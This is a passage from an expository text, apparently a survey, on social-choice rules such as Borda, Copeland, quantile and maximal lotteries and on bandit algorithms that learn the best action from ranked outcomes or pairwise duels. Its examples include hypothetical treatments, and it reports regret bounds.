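Only equal probabilities satisfy all three, so the maximal lottery plays each die one third of the time.

When the wins in a cycle have different sizes, the lottery's probabilities differ too. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) notes that every action the lottery might play has an expected payoff of exactly zero against the lottery, so the inequalities become equations. In this example, 0.8 · p(B) = 0.2 · p(C) and 0.8 · p(A) = 0.2 · p(C), so the lottery plays A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time. The Borda winner is A, with 0.65 against 0.50 for C and 0.35 for B. A's average is high because it usually beats B, but an opponent who knew that the agent favored A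 would name C, which beats A with probability 0.6.

Larger problems call for linear programming, a standard method for finding the highest value of a quantity under linear conditions. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and a guaranteed payoff v. The program maximizes v under these conditions:

- Σ p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ v for every action b.
- No p(a) is negative, and together they add up to 1.

The highest v is always 0, and the probabilities that achieve it form a maximal lottery. According to Lanctot and colleagues, the time needed to compute these probabilities grows only polynomially with the size of the table of margins.

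For the treatments, the solution is to play Risky with probability 1. Brandl and colleagues show that any Condorcet winner is the only maximal lottery. More generally, *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) states that choosing one action for certain is a maximal lottery exactly when that action is a weak Condorcet winner. A maximal lottery is less useful for ranking all the actions. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) ranks items by their probability in the lottery, but for the treatments this would tie Mild and None at zero, although Mild is always better than None.

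### The rules applied to the treatments

The table shows what each rule looks at and which treatment it picks.

| Rule | Risky | Mild | None | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (share of first places) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | Risky |
| Borda score | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 | Mild |
| Antiplurality (share of ballots not in last place) | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Mild |
| Condorcet | beats both | beats None | beats neither | Risky |
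| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 | Risky |
| Median | full recovery | slight improvement | no change | Risky |
| 0.25-quantile | death | slight improvement | no change | Mild |
| Maximal lottery (probability) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Risky |

No rule picks None, because Mild dominates it. An action that dominates another beats it directly and does at least as well against every other action, so it has higher Borda and Copeland scores. A maximal lottery gives a dominated action zero probability, since otherwise an opponent could gain by choosing the action that dominates it. A quantile can tie the two, as with the medicines, but it can't rank the dominated action higher.

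The rules disagree about whether Risky or Mild is better, just as the two codings of the outcomes did, so choosing a rule settles the trade-off that the ranking left open.

### How often the winners coincide

Zoghi and colleagues used search-engine data to measure how often four rules agree. Their actions were 136 "rankers", each of which orders web documents by a single feature, such as PageRank, a score based on the links between pages. The features and the expert judgments of relevance came from MSLR, a dataset published by Microsoft. To compare two rankers, they mixed the two result lists and simulated a user clicking on the documents. They estimated the win probabilities for each pair from 400,000 such comparisons. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers at each size up to 136 and worked out the winners.

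Besides the Copeland winner, the Borda winner and the maximal lottery, they included the random-walk winner. This is the action where a walker would spend the most time if they moved repeatedly between actions and were more likely to move to one that tends to beat the current one. In the version of the walk that Dudík and colleagues use, the walker would spend about 43 percent of the time at Mild, 40 percent at Risky and 17 percent at None, so this rule picks Mild, as Borda's does.

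The next table gives the percentage of subsets in which two rules shared a winner. For the maximal lottery, any action with positive probability counted as a winner.

| | Copeland | Maximal lottery | Borda | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 100 | 99.94 | 51.49 | 56.15 |
| Maximal lottery | 99.94 | 100 | 77.66 | 82.11 |
| Borda | 51.49 | 77.66 | 100 | 94.81 |
| Random walk | 56.15 | 82.11 | 94.81 | 100 |

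The Copeland and Borda winners coincided only about half the time, so disagreements like the one over the treatments are not limited to contrived examples. Copeland and the maximal lottery matched almost perfectly, partly because both rules pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, and partly because a lottery over several actions has several chances to match. Those extra chances also help explain why the lottery overlapped with Borda more often than Copeland did. Even so, the lottery included all the Copeland winners in 94.2 percent of cases. Dudík and colleagues, who share an author with this study and used the same dataset, found that most lotteries involved just one or three actions. None of their more than one million samples produced a lottery over more than five.

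These percentages depend on how the simulated users behaved. Zoghi and colleagues assumed that users wanted to learn about several sides of a topic and kept reading after finding a relevant document. Under this assumption, the chance that a Condorcet winner existed fell quickly as the number of rankers grew. Under two other common click models, the full set of 136 rankers had a Condorcet winner.

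Dudík and colleagues also constructed a case with five actions in which the maximal lottery leaves out the Copeland winner. The first three actions form a cycle, each beating the next with probability 0.75. The fourth action beats the second and third with probability 0.6 and the fifth with probability 0.75, but it beats the first with probability only 0.25. The fourth action has three wins and the highest average win probability, so it is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. The maximal lottery plays the first three actions equally often, and the fourth wins only about 48 percent of the time against that mixture.

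### What speaks for each rule

An agent that must always act can't rely on the Condorcet rule alone, because a Condorcet winner may not exist. This problem is more serious when there are more options. Brandl and colleagues cite a simulation of elections with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the time with three candidates but 59 percent with fifty. They also report that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner.

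The table compares the rules on three practical points. The last column gives the death rate above which each rule switches from Risky to Mild, assuming Risky cures every patient it doesn't kill.

| Rule | Always gives an answer? | Setting to choose | Death rate at which it switches to Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | no | none | 50% |
| Copeland | yes | none | 50% |
| Borda | yes | none | 33.3% |
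| Other positional rules | yes | points for each place | from 0% (antiplurality) to 50% (plurality) |
| Quantile | yes | q | q |
| Maximal lottery | yes, as probabilities | none | 50% |

If Risky kills a share d of patients, its Borda score is 1 − d and Mild's is (1 + d)/2, so Risky scores higher when d is below one third. Without None as an option, this limit would rise to one half.

None of these limits depends on how terrible death is. If Risky killed one patient in a million, every rule in the table would pick it over Mild except antiplurality and a quantile with q at one in a million or lower. A quantile's main attraction in medicine or safety engineering is that the designer can state directly how many deaths are acceptable. Below that limit, further reductions in deaths don't affect the quantile rule's choice, whereas each death avoided raises a treatment's pairwise win probabilities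 at least slightly. An agent could also screen out dangerous actions before applying any of these rules.

The rules differ in how often they leave a tie. Copeland scores are whole numbers when no pair is evenly matched, so several actions can easily share the top score, as the dice do. Quantiles tie whenever two actions have the same outcome at the chosen point, which happens often on a scale with few outcomes. Borda scores tie exactly only when the probabilities happen to line up. Brandl and colleagues show that the maximal lottery is almost always unique too. An exception is when there are only two actions and they are evenly matched, since any mixture of them wins half the time.

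The chief objection to maximal lotteries is that they can leave the decision to chance. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would find this intolerable in a presidential election, but think it reasonable for a group that votes repeatedly on where to have lunch or for a radio station choosing the next song. The choices average out over many votes, whereas someone who chooses only once may prefer a sure outcome. The probabilities can also be used as shares of time or money, without drawing lots. A maximal lottery also randomizes less than some alternatives. Random dictatorship, for example, picks one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, which would give patients Risky 51 percent of the time and Mild 49 percent, even though Risky is the Condorcet winner.

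A patient who gets only one treatment has more reason to object to the lottery. Before the draw, the lottery guarantees that no single action beats it more than half the time. After the draw, the agent holds one die, and another die beats it five times in nine. The guarantee is worth most when an opponent can learn how the agent chooses and respond to it. Most medical decisions involve no such opponent, so it is harder to say what the patient gains.

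## Learning the best action from ranked outcomes

All these rules need win probabilities or outcome distributions, which an agent usually has to learn by trial. Suppose a clinic treats one patient at a time and records each result as a label, such as "slight improvement". It wants to find the best treatment while giving as few patients as possible a worse one. This is a multi-armed bandit problem with ranked labels instead of payoffs, which Xu and colleagues call the qualitative dueling bandit problem.

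Regret depends on which winner the clinic is looking for. For the Condorcet winner, the regret from each trial of another treatment is the probability that the winner beats that treatment, minus one half. For the Borda winner, it is the difference between the two treatments' Borda scores. Among Risky, Mild and None, the Condorcet winner is Risky, which beats Mild with probability 0.51, so giving a patient Mild adds 0.01 to the regret. If the clinic is looking for the Borda winner, which is Mild, giving Mild adds no regret and giving Risky adds 0.235.

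### Counting outcomes instead of staging duels

The clinic can count how often each treatment has led to each label. This makes better use of its trials than running duels, in which it tries two treatments and records which outcome ranked higher, tossing a coin if they tied. Each duel uses two trials to produce one result.

Suppose ten trials of action A gave 2 poor, 3 fair and 5 good results, and ten trials of action B gave 4 poor, 4 fair and 2 good. Pairing every result of A with every result of B makes 100 pairs. A's result ranks higher in 52 of them and ties in 30, so if a tie counts as half a win, the estimated probability that A beats B is 0.67. Duels, which pair each result of A with a single result of B, would give only ten comparisons from the same twenty trials. Using all 100 pairs keeps the estimate from depending on which results happened to be paired, though the pairs are not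 independent because each result appears in ten of them.

The next trial of A also improves the estimates of how A compares with every other action. Joppen and Fürnkranz compare duels to a sports league, where teams have to play one another to determine which is best. If each team's quality could be measured separately, one measurement per team would be enough.

### Thompson Condorcet sampling

A bandit learner has to divide its trials between the action that looks best so far and others that might turn out better. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, does this by acting on random guesses that fit the data. The version by Xu and colleagues for the Condorcet winner has four steps:

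1. Try every action a fixed number of times (ten in their experiments) and count the labels.
2. For each action, draw a random set of label probabilities that is plausible given its counts. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the counts plus one. For counts of 2, 3 and 5, the parameters are 3, 4 and 6, so the drawn probabilities average 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13.
3. Work out the win probabilities as if the drawn numbers were true. If some action wins at least half the time against every other, try it. If there is no such action, draw again.
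4. Add the new label to the counts and go back to step 2.

The draws for an action with few trials vary widely, so that action sometimes ranks highest and the learner tries it again. As trials accumulate, the draws settle near the observed frequencies.

Xu and colleagues prove that if a Condorcet winner exists and the first step is long enough, regret after T trials grows no faster than about

Σ Δ(a) / KL(a) · ln T,

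where the sum runs over the inferior actions and Δ(a) is the cost of one trial of a. KL(a) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly data can tell two distributions apart. Here it compares a's true label distribution with the most similar one that would let a break even with the winner. Logarithmic growth is slow: going from a thousand trials to a million only doubles ln T.

This rate can be far better than any rate possible with duels. In an example of the kind Xu and colleagues use in their proof, the only outcomes are success and failure. The better action fails about once in 22,000 trials, and the worse one fails once in ten. The better action wins only 55 percent of duels, because about 90 percent of them are ties settled by a coin toss. A learner that sees only the winners therefore has to distinguish a 55 percent win rate from a 50 percent one. If the learner counts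 outcomes instead, each failure of the worse action is strong evidence, because the better action hardly ever fails. Measured by the divergence, one trial of the worse action gives about 135 times as much information as one duel. Xu and colleagues show that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

They also tested the method on search engines. The learner picked one of several rankers, saw a random query, and learned only the relevance grade of the ranker's top document. On two datasets, one with five grades and one with three, Thompson Condorcet sampling had lower regret than four algorithms built for duels. The constant terms in the full bound grow exponentially with the number of actions, which would be a concern in practice, but the method still performed best with 15 rankers.

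### Why the same idea can fail for the Borda winner

Thompson Borda sampling follows the same steps, except that the learner tries the action with the highest Borda score in the draw. Some action always has the highest score, so the learner never needs to redraw. Xu and colleagues simulated the method on three actions and four labels, shown here with Borda scores and names added.

| | Label 1 (worst) | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 (best) | Borda score |
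|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6250 |
| Split | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5875 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2875 |

Steady and Split beat each other half the time, so only their results against Poor separate them. Steady's lead over Split is one eighth of the difference between Poor's chance of label 2 and its chance of label 4, or 0.3/8 = 0.0375. To choose between the two good actions, the learner therefore needs the probabilities of both labels under Poor.

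After ten trials of Poor, there is about a 4 percent chance that label 4 has come up more often than label 2. If it has, the learner wrongly prefers Split, and only more trials of Poor can correct the mistake. But Thompson sampling tries an action only when it looks best in a draw, and Poor almost never does because it looks so much worse than the others.

The Condorcet version avoids this problem. The learner tries another action in place of the Condorcet winner only if that action beats the winner at least half the time in the draw. That comparison involves only those two actions, and each trial of the wrong one supplies data that help correct the error. A bad estimate of a third action can keep the true winner from winning a draw, but it can't put an inferior action ahead of the true winner.

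Xu and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson Borda sampling can grow as a power of the number of trials, T, which eventually exceeds any multiple of ln T. The proof guarantees an exponent of only about 3/32. Ignoring constants, T raised to that exponent stays below ln T until roughly 10¹⁷ trials, so the theorem alone gives little reason for concern in a clinic. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the distributions of the two good actions, which Xu and colleagues concede may be unrealistic. Their simulation is stronger evidence of a practical problem, because regret still grew like a power of T without this assumption.

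### Borda-UCB

The alternative is a version of the upper confidence bound method, UCB. Ordinary UCB adds a bonus to each action's average reward and tries the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the action more often, so neglected actions get another chance. Borda-UCB replaces the average reward with the estimated Borda score and changes the bonus to

β(a) = γ(a) + the average of γ(b) over all other actions b, where γ(a) = √(α ln t / N(a)).

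N(a) is the number of times action a has been tried, t is the total number of trials so far, and α is a setting. Suppose there are three actions and 10,000 trials, with 9,000 for the favorite and 500 for each of the others. If α is 6, about the lowest value that the regret guarantee allows for three actions, the favorite's bonus is 0.41. Only 0.08 of this comes from uncertainty about the favorite itself, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the actions it is compared with.

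Borda-UCB also changes how the learner uses the totals. If the action with the highest total is among those the learner has tried most, the learner tries it. Otherwise, the learner tries every action except the most-tried ones. So whenever it needs to check Split, it also gathers data on Poor.

If every inferior action trails the best by the same gap Δ, Borda-UCB's regret is of order K ln T/Δ², where K is the number of actions, compared with K ln T/Δ for ordinary UCB with numerical rewards. In both settings, telling two close actions apart takes on the order of ln T/Δ² trials. With numerical rewards, the learner can try the nearly best action, and each trial adds only Δ to the regret. In the example above, it has to try Poor, and each trial adds 0.34 however close Steady and Split are. Xu and colleagues prove that, in some cases with three actions, this higher regret is unavoidable for any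 learner that keeps its regret below every power of T across all cases.

A trial of Poor loses nine times as much as a trial of Split, so in the simulation Borda-UCB fell behind early and took many rounds to overtake Thompson Borda sampling. On the search data, both did better than two older algorithms that explore first and then commit to one action. Xu and colleagues suspect that the bad cases for Thompson Borda sampling are rare, but they don't know what conditions rule them out. Even so, Thompson Borda sampling may be the better choice for a short run.

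### O-UCB and its disputed guarantee

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) propose a simpler method, O-UCB, which tries the action with the highest value of

B(a) + 2C √(2 ln n / n(a)),

where B(a) is the estimated Borda score, n the number of trials so far, n(a) the number of trials of a, and C a setting that controls exploration. The bonus depends only on the action's own count. Yet Joppen and Fürnkranz themselves point out that a Borda score depends on the outcomes of all the other actions.

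They state that O-UCB's regret is at most of order Σ ln n/Δ(a), summed over the inferior actions, which is as good as ordinary UCB. This appears to contradict the lower bound of Xu and colleagues. Halving the gap between two leading actions roughly doubles the claimed upper bound but quadruples the lower bound in the hard cases, so for a small enough gap the upper bound would be below the lower bound. Both results can be right only if the constant hidden in O-UCB's bound depends on the problem, and nothing in the theorem's wording suggests that it does.

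O-UCB could also have too little data on Poor to rank Steady and Split correctly if those two were very close, much like Thompson Borda sampling. It keeps trying Poor because an action's bonus grows slowly while the action goes untried. But the number of these tries depends on how far Poor trails Steady and Split, not on how close those two are to each other.

The paper by Joppen and Fürnkranz links to the proof in a footnote but does not print it. The paper also doesn't cite the earlier one by Xu and colleagues or reconcile the two results. O-UCB may still work well in practice, but its guarantee should be treated as unconfirmed.

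### A simulated trial with deaths

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested O-UCB on four imaginary treatments, scoring wellbeing from 0 (death) to 1 (the best outcome). The names and Borda scores in this table are not from their paper.

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average wellbeing | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good gamble | 1 (80%), death (20%) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mild | always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| None | always 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
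| Bad gamble | 1 (20%), death (80%) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The test included UCB, which used the numerical scores; O-UCB, which used only the order of those scores; MultiSBM, which learns by comparing each outcome with the previous one; and OH-UCB, a hierarchical version of O-UCB. Each algorithm treated 500 patients, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The next table gives deaths and average wellbeing at three levels of the exploration setting c.

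| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.4 | c = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 42.40 deaths, 0.739 | 80.45 deaths, 0.780 | 71.45 deaths, 0.700 |
| O-UCB | 39.75 deaths, 0.737 | 84.45 deaths, 0.784 | 82.85 deaths, 0.714 |
| MultiSBM | 55.15 deaths, 0.725 | 67.40 deaths, 0.709 | 100.85 deaths, 0.617 |
| OH-UCB | 2.60 deaths, 0.699 | 4.60 deaths, 0.699 | 33.30 deaths, 0.680 |

The good gamble is the best treatment by both average score and Borda score. Giving it to everyone would kill 100 patients on average and yield a wellbeing of 0.8, while giving everyone Mild would kill nobody and yield 0.7. At c = 0.4, UCB and O-UCB came close to the results of always choosing the good gamble, so their 80 or so deaths were not a failure to learn. The lower death counts at c = 0.1 probably come from runs in which the learner stopped choosing the good gamble after an early death and explored too little to return to it.

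UCB and O-UCB agree here only because of the scores that Joppen and Fürnkranz chose. If Mild were worth 0.85, UCB would choose it, while O-UCB would still choose the good gamble. UCB would also choose Mild if death counted as −1 instead of 0, because the good gamble would then average 0.6. Joppen and Fürnkranz argue that no numerical score can express the aim of minimizing deaths first and maximizing wellbeing second. That is true if the score has to work for every possible set of treatments, but for these four, any value for death below −0.5 would give UCB the same target as OH-UCB.

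### How OH-UCB screens treatments

The OH-UCB variant first compares treatments only by whether patients live or die, drops the deadlier ones, and then compares the rest on the full scale. It runs a separate copy of O-UCB at each of these two levels. For every new patient, it tests each treatment against the one that leads at the first level.

The test is the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same counts of pairs as the win probability. If the leader a has had m trials and its rival b has had n, the test computes

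z = (P · mn − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12),

where P is the estimated probability that a beats b at this level. The rival is out if z exceeds a threshold, which Joppen and Fürnkranz set at 0.65. Suppose that Mild leads after 15 patients without a death, and that 3 of the 15 patients on the good gamble have died. Mild's win probability is 0.6 and z is 0.93, so the good gamble is out.

A threshold of 0.65 is very low by the usual standards of statistics. Under a normal distribution, z exceeds it by chance about 26 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the commonly used threshold of 1.645. The formula partly makes up for this by omitting the usual correction for ties, which results in a lower z. When most patients survive, most pairs tie, and the correction would raise z in this example from 0.93 to about 1.8.

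Even so, the test can rule out a treatment on very little evidence. It applies once both treatments have had more than three trials each and more than twenty combined. If 17 patients have taken Mild and survived, one death among the first four patients on another treatment gives a z of 0.76 and rules that treatment out, even if its true death rate is one in a thousand. More survivors on Mild raise z further, but the exploration bonus can eventually bring the treatment back.

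OH-UCB doesn't need a number for how bad death is, but its designer must still decide which outcomes the first level separates, such as whether to group severe disability with death or with full health. The designer must also set a threshold for how much evidence of extra deaths is enough to give up a treatment that helps most people. The size of the trial also affects what death rate is tolerated, without anyone choosing that rate, because the test ignores differences in death rates that are too small to detect. The algorithm will therefore tolerate a higher death rate in a clinic with 500 patients than in one with 500,000.

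### Learning a quantile

A quantile depends only on an action's own outcomes, so a learner looking for the best action never has to study a bad one just to compare two good ones. *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (Szorenyi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2015) introduced comparing actions by quantiles for rewards that a learner can rank but not average.

The algorithm in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* shows how such learning works. It tries each remaining action once per round and sorts that action's outcomes from worst to best. After n rounds, it takes the outcomes at positions n(q − D) and n(q + D) as lower and upper limits for the q-quantile, where

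D = √(ln(4Kn²/δ) / (2n))

and δ is the accepted chance of error. If one action's lower limit ranks at least as high as another's upper limit, the algorithm drops the other action. It stops when one action is left.

The closer the outcome probabilities are to q, the longer this takes. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the algorithm is comparing Mild with Risky, which kills 49 percent of patients. At the 0.25-quantile, it can drop Risky once D falls to 0.24, which takes about 130 trials of each treatment. At the median, Risky is the better treatment, but only because 49 percent is just below one half, so D has to fall to 0.01 before the algorithm can drop Mild. This takes about 146,000 trials of each.

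Ranked labels cause a further difficulty because many outcomes share a label, so an action's cumulative probability rises in jumps. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that the algorithm of Szorenyi and colleagues may never stop if q falls on such a jump and the learner must find the exact best action. The paper's own algorithm stops in these cases if the problem is solvable. But when two actions are tied for the best quantile, as often happens on a short scale, no amount of data can identify a single best action. A learner can avoid running forever by accepting a nearly best action, but it must then choose a tolerance without knowing how far apart the actions are.

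Better confidence limits can greatly reduce the number of trials a learner needs. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2021) derives limits that work on any ranked scale and stay valid however often the learner checks the data. After 1,000 outcomes, one can be 95 percent confident that an action's true median lies between about the 435th and 565th outcomes, sorted from worst to best. In the paper's simulations, the resulting algorithm needed five to fifty times fewer trials than earlier ones.

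None of this determines which quantile the learner should use. *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (Zhang and Ong, 2021) treats the quantile level q as a modeling choice. In one of its examples, vaccine B has the higher average efficacy (4.0 against 3.5), but vaccine A has the higher median (3.5 against 2.8), and a cautious agency would prefer A because it produces fewer poor results. The paper also suggests choosing q to reduce the risk of error, since the actions differ more at some quantiles than at others. This does no harm when the same action is best at every candidate value of q, as in the paper's illustration. With Risky and Mild, however, the 0.25-quantile is far easier to learn than the median, but using it changes which treatment is best. The paper's error bounds also assume continuous numerical rewards, so they don't apply to ranked labels.

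A quantile learner can work with even less than a full label. In *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025), the learner never sees an outcome and is told only whether each trial's result was at or below a given level. It narrows down each action's quantile by a binary search that allows for chance variation in the answers, and drops actions when the upper limit on their quantile is too low. Lau and Scarlett prove that, under mild conditions, the number of trials it needs is within logarithmic factors of the minimum for a learner that sees every outcome.

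Yes-or-no answers suit quantiles, which depend only on how often results fall at or below a level. Lau and Scarlett cite earlier work on averages in which regret under a one-bit scheme grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards. The number of trials their own method for quantiles needs grows only with the logarithm of the range. They assume numerical rewards and place a fine grid of levels over the range. With ranked outcomes, the labels could serve as the grid. On the four-label scale from death to full recovery, a clinic could then locate a treatment's median by first asking whether patients ended up better than before. If most did, it would next ask whether patients recovered fully, and otherwise whether they survived.

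## Learning the best action from comparisons between actions

The clinic sees a label for every outcome, but many learners get less information. The search engine in Ailon and colleagues' example learns only which of two ranking methods attracted the click. Learning from comparisons alone can be slower for two reasons. Some ordinal objectives, such as the Borda score, are slow to learn whatever the learner observes. A learner with a numerical objective, such as the highest average reward, may also lack information it needs when it observes only an order.

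### Dueling bandits and their regret

In each round of a dueling bandit problem with T rounds, a learner picks two of K actions, possibly the same one twice, and observes only which one wins. The clinic would face this problem if it treated patients in pairs and learned only which patient in each pair did better.

Each round involves two actions, so regret must account for two shortfalls. Hilgendorf (2018), in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, distinguishes strong regret, which averages the two shortfalls, from weak regret, which counts only the smaller one. If shortfalls are measured against Risky, the Condorcet winner, then choosing Risky and Mild adds 0.005 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. Strong regret suits the clinic, where both patients have to live with their treatment, while weak regret suits a website that suggests two restaurants to a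 user who will visit only the better one. From here on, regret means strong regret unless stated otherwise.

Strong regret stops growing only when the learner plays the best action against itself. Comparing an action with itself gives no information, so the learner has to decide when it has enough evidence to stop comparing different actions.

### Finding a Condorcet winner

Interleaved Filter, which Yisong Yue and colleagues published in 2012, makes that decision with confidence intervals. Hilgendorf describes these steps:

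1. Pick a random action as the candidate and put the others in a pool.
2. Duel the candidate against each action in the pool in turn. For each pair, keep the share of duels that the candidate has won and a confidence interval around that share.
3. If an interval lies entirely above one half, drop the action that the candidate is beating. If it lies entirely below one half, drop the candidate, make the other action the new candidate, discard all the estimates and go back to step 2.
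4. When the pool is empty, play the candidate against itself for the remaining rounds.

Each interval is wide enough that its chance of missing the true probability is at most 1/(TK²). A standard interval extends √(ln(2TK²)/(2n)) on either side of the observed share after n duels. With the three treatments, a million rounds, and None as the first candidate, Mild wins every duel against None. After 34 duels, the interval for None's chance of beating Mild lies below one half, so Mild becomes the candidate. Only Risky is left in the pool. Since Mild wins 49 percent of its duels with Risky, the learner typically needs about 84,000 more duels to drop Mild, which adds about 420 to the regret.

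The regret of Interleaved Filter is at most of order K ln K · ln T/ε, where ε is the amount by which the best action's win probability against the second-best exceeds one half. A second version removes the factor ln K. Whenever the candidate changes, it also drops every action that the old candidate was beating, however narrowly. This shortcut is reasonable if better actions beat weak ones by wider margins, but the treatments don't follow that pattern, since Risky is better than Mild yet beats None far less often than Mild does. There is about a 39 percent chance that None has won more than half of its 34 duels with Risky by the time Mild replaces it, in which case the second version permanently drops Risky, the Condorcet winner.

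Both guarantees assume that the actions can be ranked in a single order from best to worst. The three dice have no such order, so the filter would select one die without detecting that a die it dropped earlier beats it.

No learner can achieve a regret much lower than K ln T/ε. Distinguishing a win probability of 1/2 + ε from 1/2 takes on the order of ln T/ε² duels. Each duel adds about ε to the regret, and the learner may have to repeat the test for each of the K actions.

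### Copeland winners and maximal lotteries

A learner looking for a Condorcet winner can discard an action after one clear defeat. A Copeland winner may lose some of its comparisons, so the learner has to keep any action that could still have the most wins. Zoghi and colleagues measure regret by how much smaller a share of rivals the chosen actions beat than the Copeland winner does. Their algorithm for small numbers of actions counts every undecided comparison as a win, picks the action with the most possible wins, and matches it against an opponent that could prove the choice wrong. They prove that regret of order K ln T is possible even without a Condorcet winner, provided no two actions are evenly matched.

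The lower limit on the margins is necessary because Copeland scores are so sensitive to win probabilities near one half that no fixed number of duels is enough to find the winner in every case. Without this limit, Copeland regret can therefore grow in proportion to T.

To find a maximal lottery, the learner can use sparring, a method from Ailon and colleagues that runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm. One copy chooses the first action and the other chooses the second, and each receives a reward of 1 if its action wins and 0 if it loses. Dudík and colleagues used this idea to approach a maximal lottery even when win probabilities change over time.

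To see why it works, let R be the most regret that either copy can have. Over all rounds, the first copy wins at most R fewer duels on average than any fixed action b would have won against the second copy's choices. The second copy has the same guarantee against the first copy's choices. In each round the two copies' win probabilities add up to 1, so adding the guarantees gives

Σ [P(b beats x) + P(b beats y)] ≤ T + 2R,

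where x and y are the two actions chosen in a round. Action b therefore beats the learner's choices with an average probability of at most ½ + R/T. This holds for every b, so the mixture of all the learner's choices is close to a maximal lottery.

Each copy can run Exp3, which makes no assumption about how rewards arise. It gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the action's estimated total reward, and it picks actions in proportion to these weights. Hilgendorf gives an upper bound on its regret of order √(2KT ln K) for K actions and T rounds, which is about 2,600 for three actions and a million rounds. With that much regret, no action would beat the learner's choices more than about 50.3 percent of the time on average.

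### Why Borda regret grows faster

*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) studies the Borda winner when win probabilities may change in every round, as users' tastes in films do. A Condorcet winner makes little sense in this setting, because the same action would have to beat all the others in every round. But some action always has the highest total Borda score, so regret can be measured against that action.

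Regret must provably grow at least as fast as K^(1/3) T^(2/3). The proof divides the actions into a good half and a bad half. Actions within the same half are evenly matched, and a good action beats a bad one with probability 0.9. The good actions therefore have Borda scores of about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3. One good action is slightly better than the rest because it beats the bad actions with probability 0.9 + ε.

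Duels between good actions can't reveal which one is best, because each action wins half the time. The learner has to match good actions against bad ones, and each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret, however small ε is. It needs on the order of K/ε² of these duels to find the best action. If it stops early and settles on the wrong good action, it loses about ε in every round, or about εT in total. The problem is hardest when these two amounts of regret are equal, which happens when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3). Both amounts are then of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

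In an ordinary bandit problem, finding the best action adds only about K/ε to the regret, and balancing that against εT gives √(KT). For ten actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants, √(KT) is about 3,200, while K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 21,500.

The win probabilities in this proof stay the same, so changing preferences do not cause the slow rate. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) confirms the slow rate for stable preferences, showing that regret is at least of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3) when d numerical features describe the actions. An algorithm that explores first and then commits nearly matches this lower bound.

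Saha and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret, at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3), nearly matches their lower bound. It adapts Exp3 by drawing both actions independently from the same weights. If action i beats action j, the estimate of i's score rises by 1/(K q(i) q(j)), where q(i) and q(j) are the probabilities of drawing them. A win in a rarely drawn pair counts for more, which makes the estimate correct on average. But dividing by two small probabilities makes the estimate noisy, so the learner has to draw every action fairly often, including the bad ones.

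When the best action leads all others by a fixed gap Δ in average Borda score, a simpler method works. The learner duels random pairs until one action's lower confidence limit is above every other action's upper limit, and then plays that action against itself. Saha and colleagues note that dropping weak actions early would not help, because the learner still needs random opponents to measure Borda scores. The regret is of order K ln(KT)/Δ². With only two actions the problem does not arise, since each informative duel adds only Δ/2 to the regret.

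Weak regret also excludes most of the regret caused by exploration. If the learner draws the second action at random, the result of the comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the first action's Borda score, and a bad second action adds no regret as long as the first is good. Hilgendorf proves a bound of order √(KT ln K) on weak Borda regret, even when preferences change arbitrarily.

The table gives bounds on strong regret, leaving out constant factors. The leads ε and Δ are defined above. The constants in the Copeland row also depend on the win probabilities.

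| Objective | Condition | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | actions form a single order, best leads by ε | K ln T/ε | K ln T/ε |
| Copeland winner | no evenly matched pair | K ln T | ln T |
| Maximal lottery | none | √(KT ln K) | √(KT) |
| Borda winner | best leads by Δ | K ln(KT)/Δ² | K/Δ² |
| Borda winner | none | (K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

The lower bound for the maximal lottery comes from cases where a Condorcet winner beats every other action by the same small margin ε. In these cases the lottery puts all its probability on the winner, and balancing K/ε against εT gives a bound of order √(KT), as before.

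The Borda objective itself causes the extra regret. Xu and colleagues showed that even a learner given a label for every outcome can't avoid regret proportional to 1/Δ² in some cases. Ailon and colleagues' search engine instead optimizes a numerical utility with a known relationship to choices, so it can come close to the regret of an ordinary bandit learner. Without such a known relationship, ordinal feedback itself becomes a handicap.

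### Ranking actions by their average reward

*Bandits with Ranking Feedback* (Maran, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has an ordinary numerical objective but never sees the numerical rewards. The learner tries one action per round and sees only how the actions rank by their average reward so far. An advertising platform could be in this position if its clients tell it which campaigns earn more on average but keep their revenues secret.

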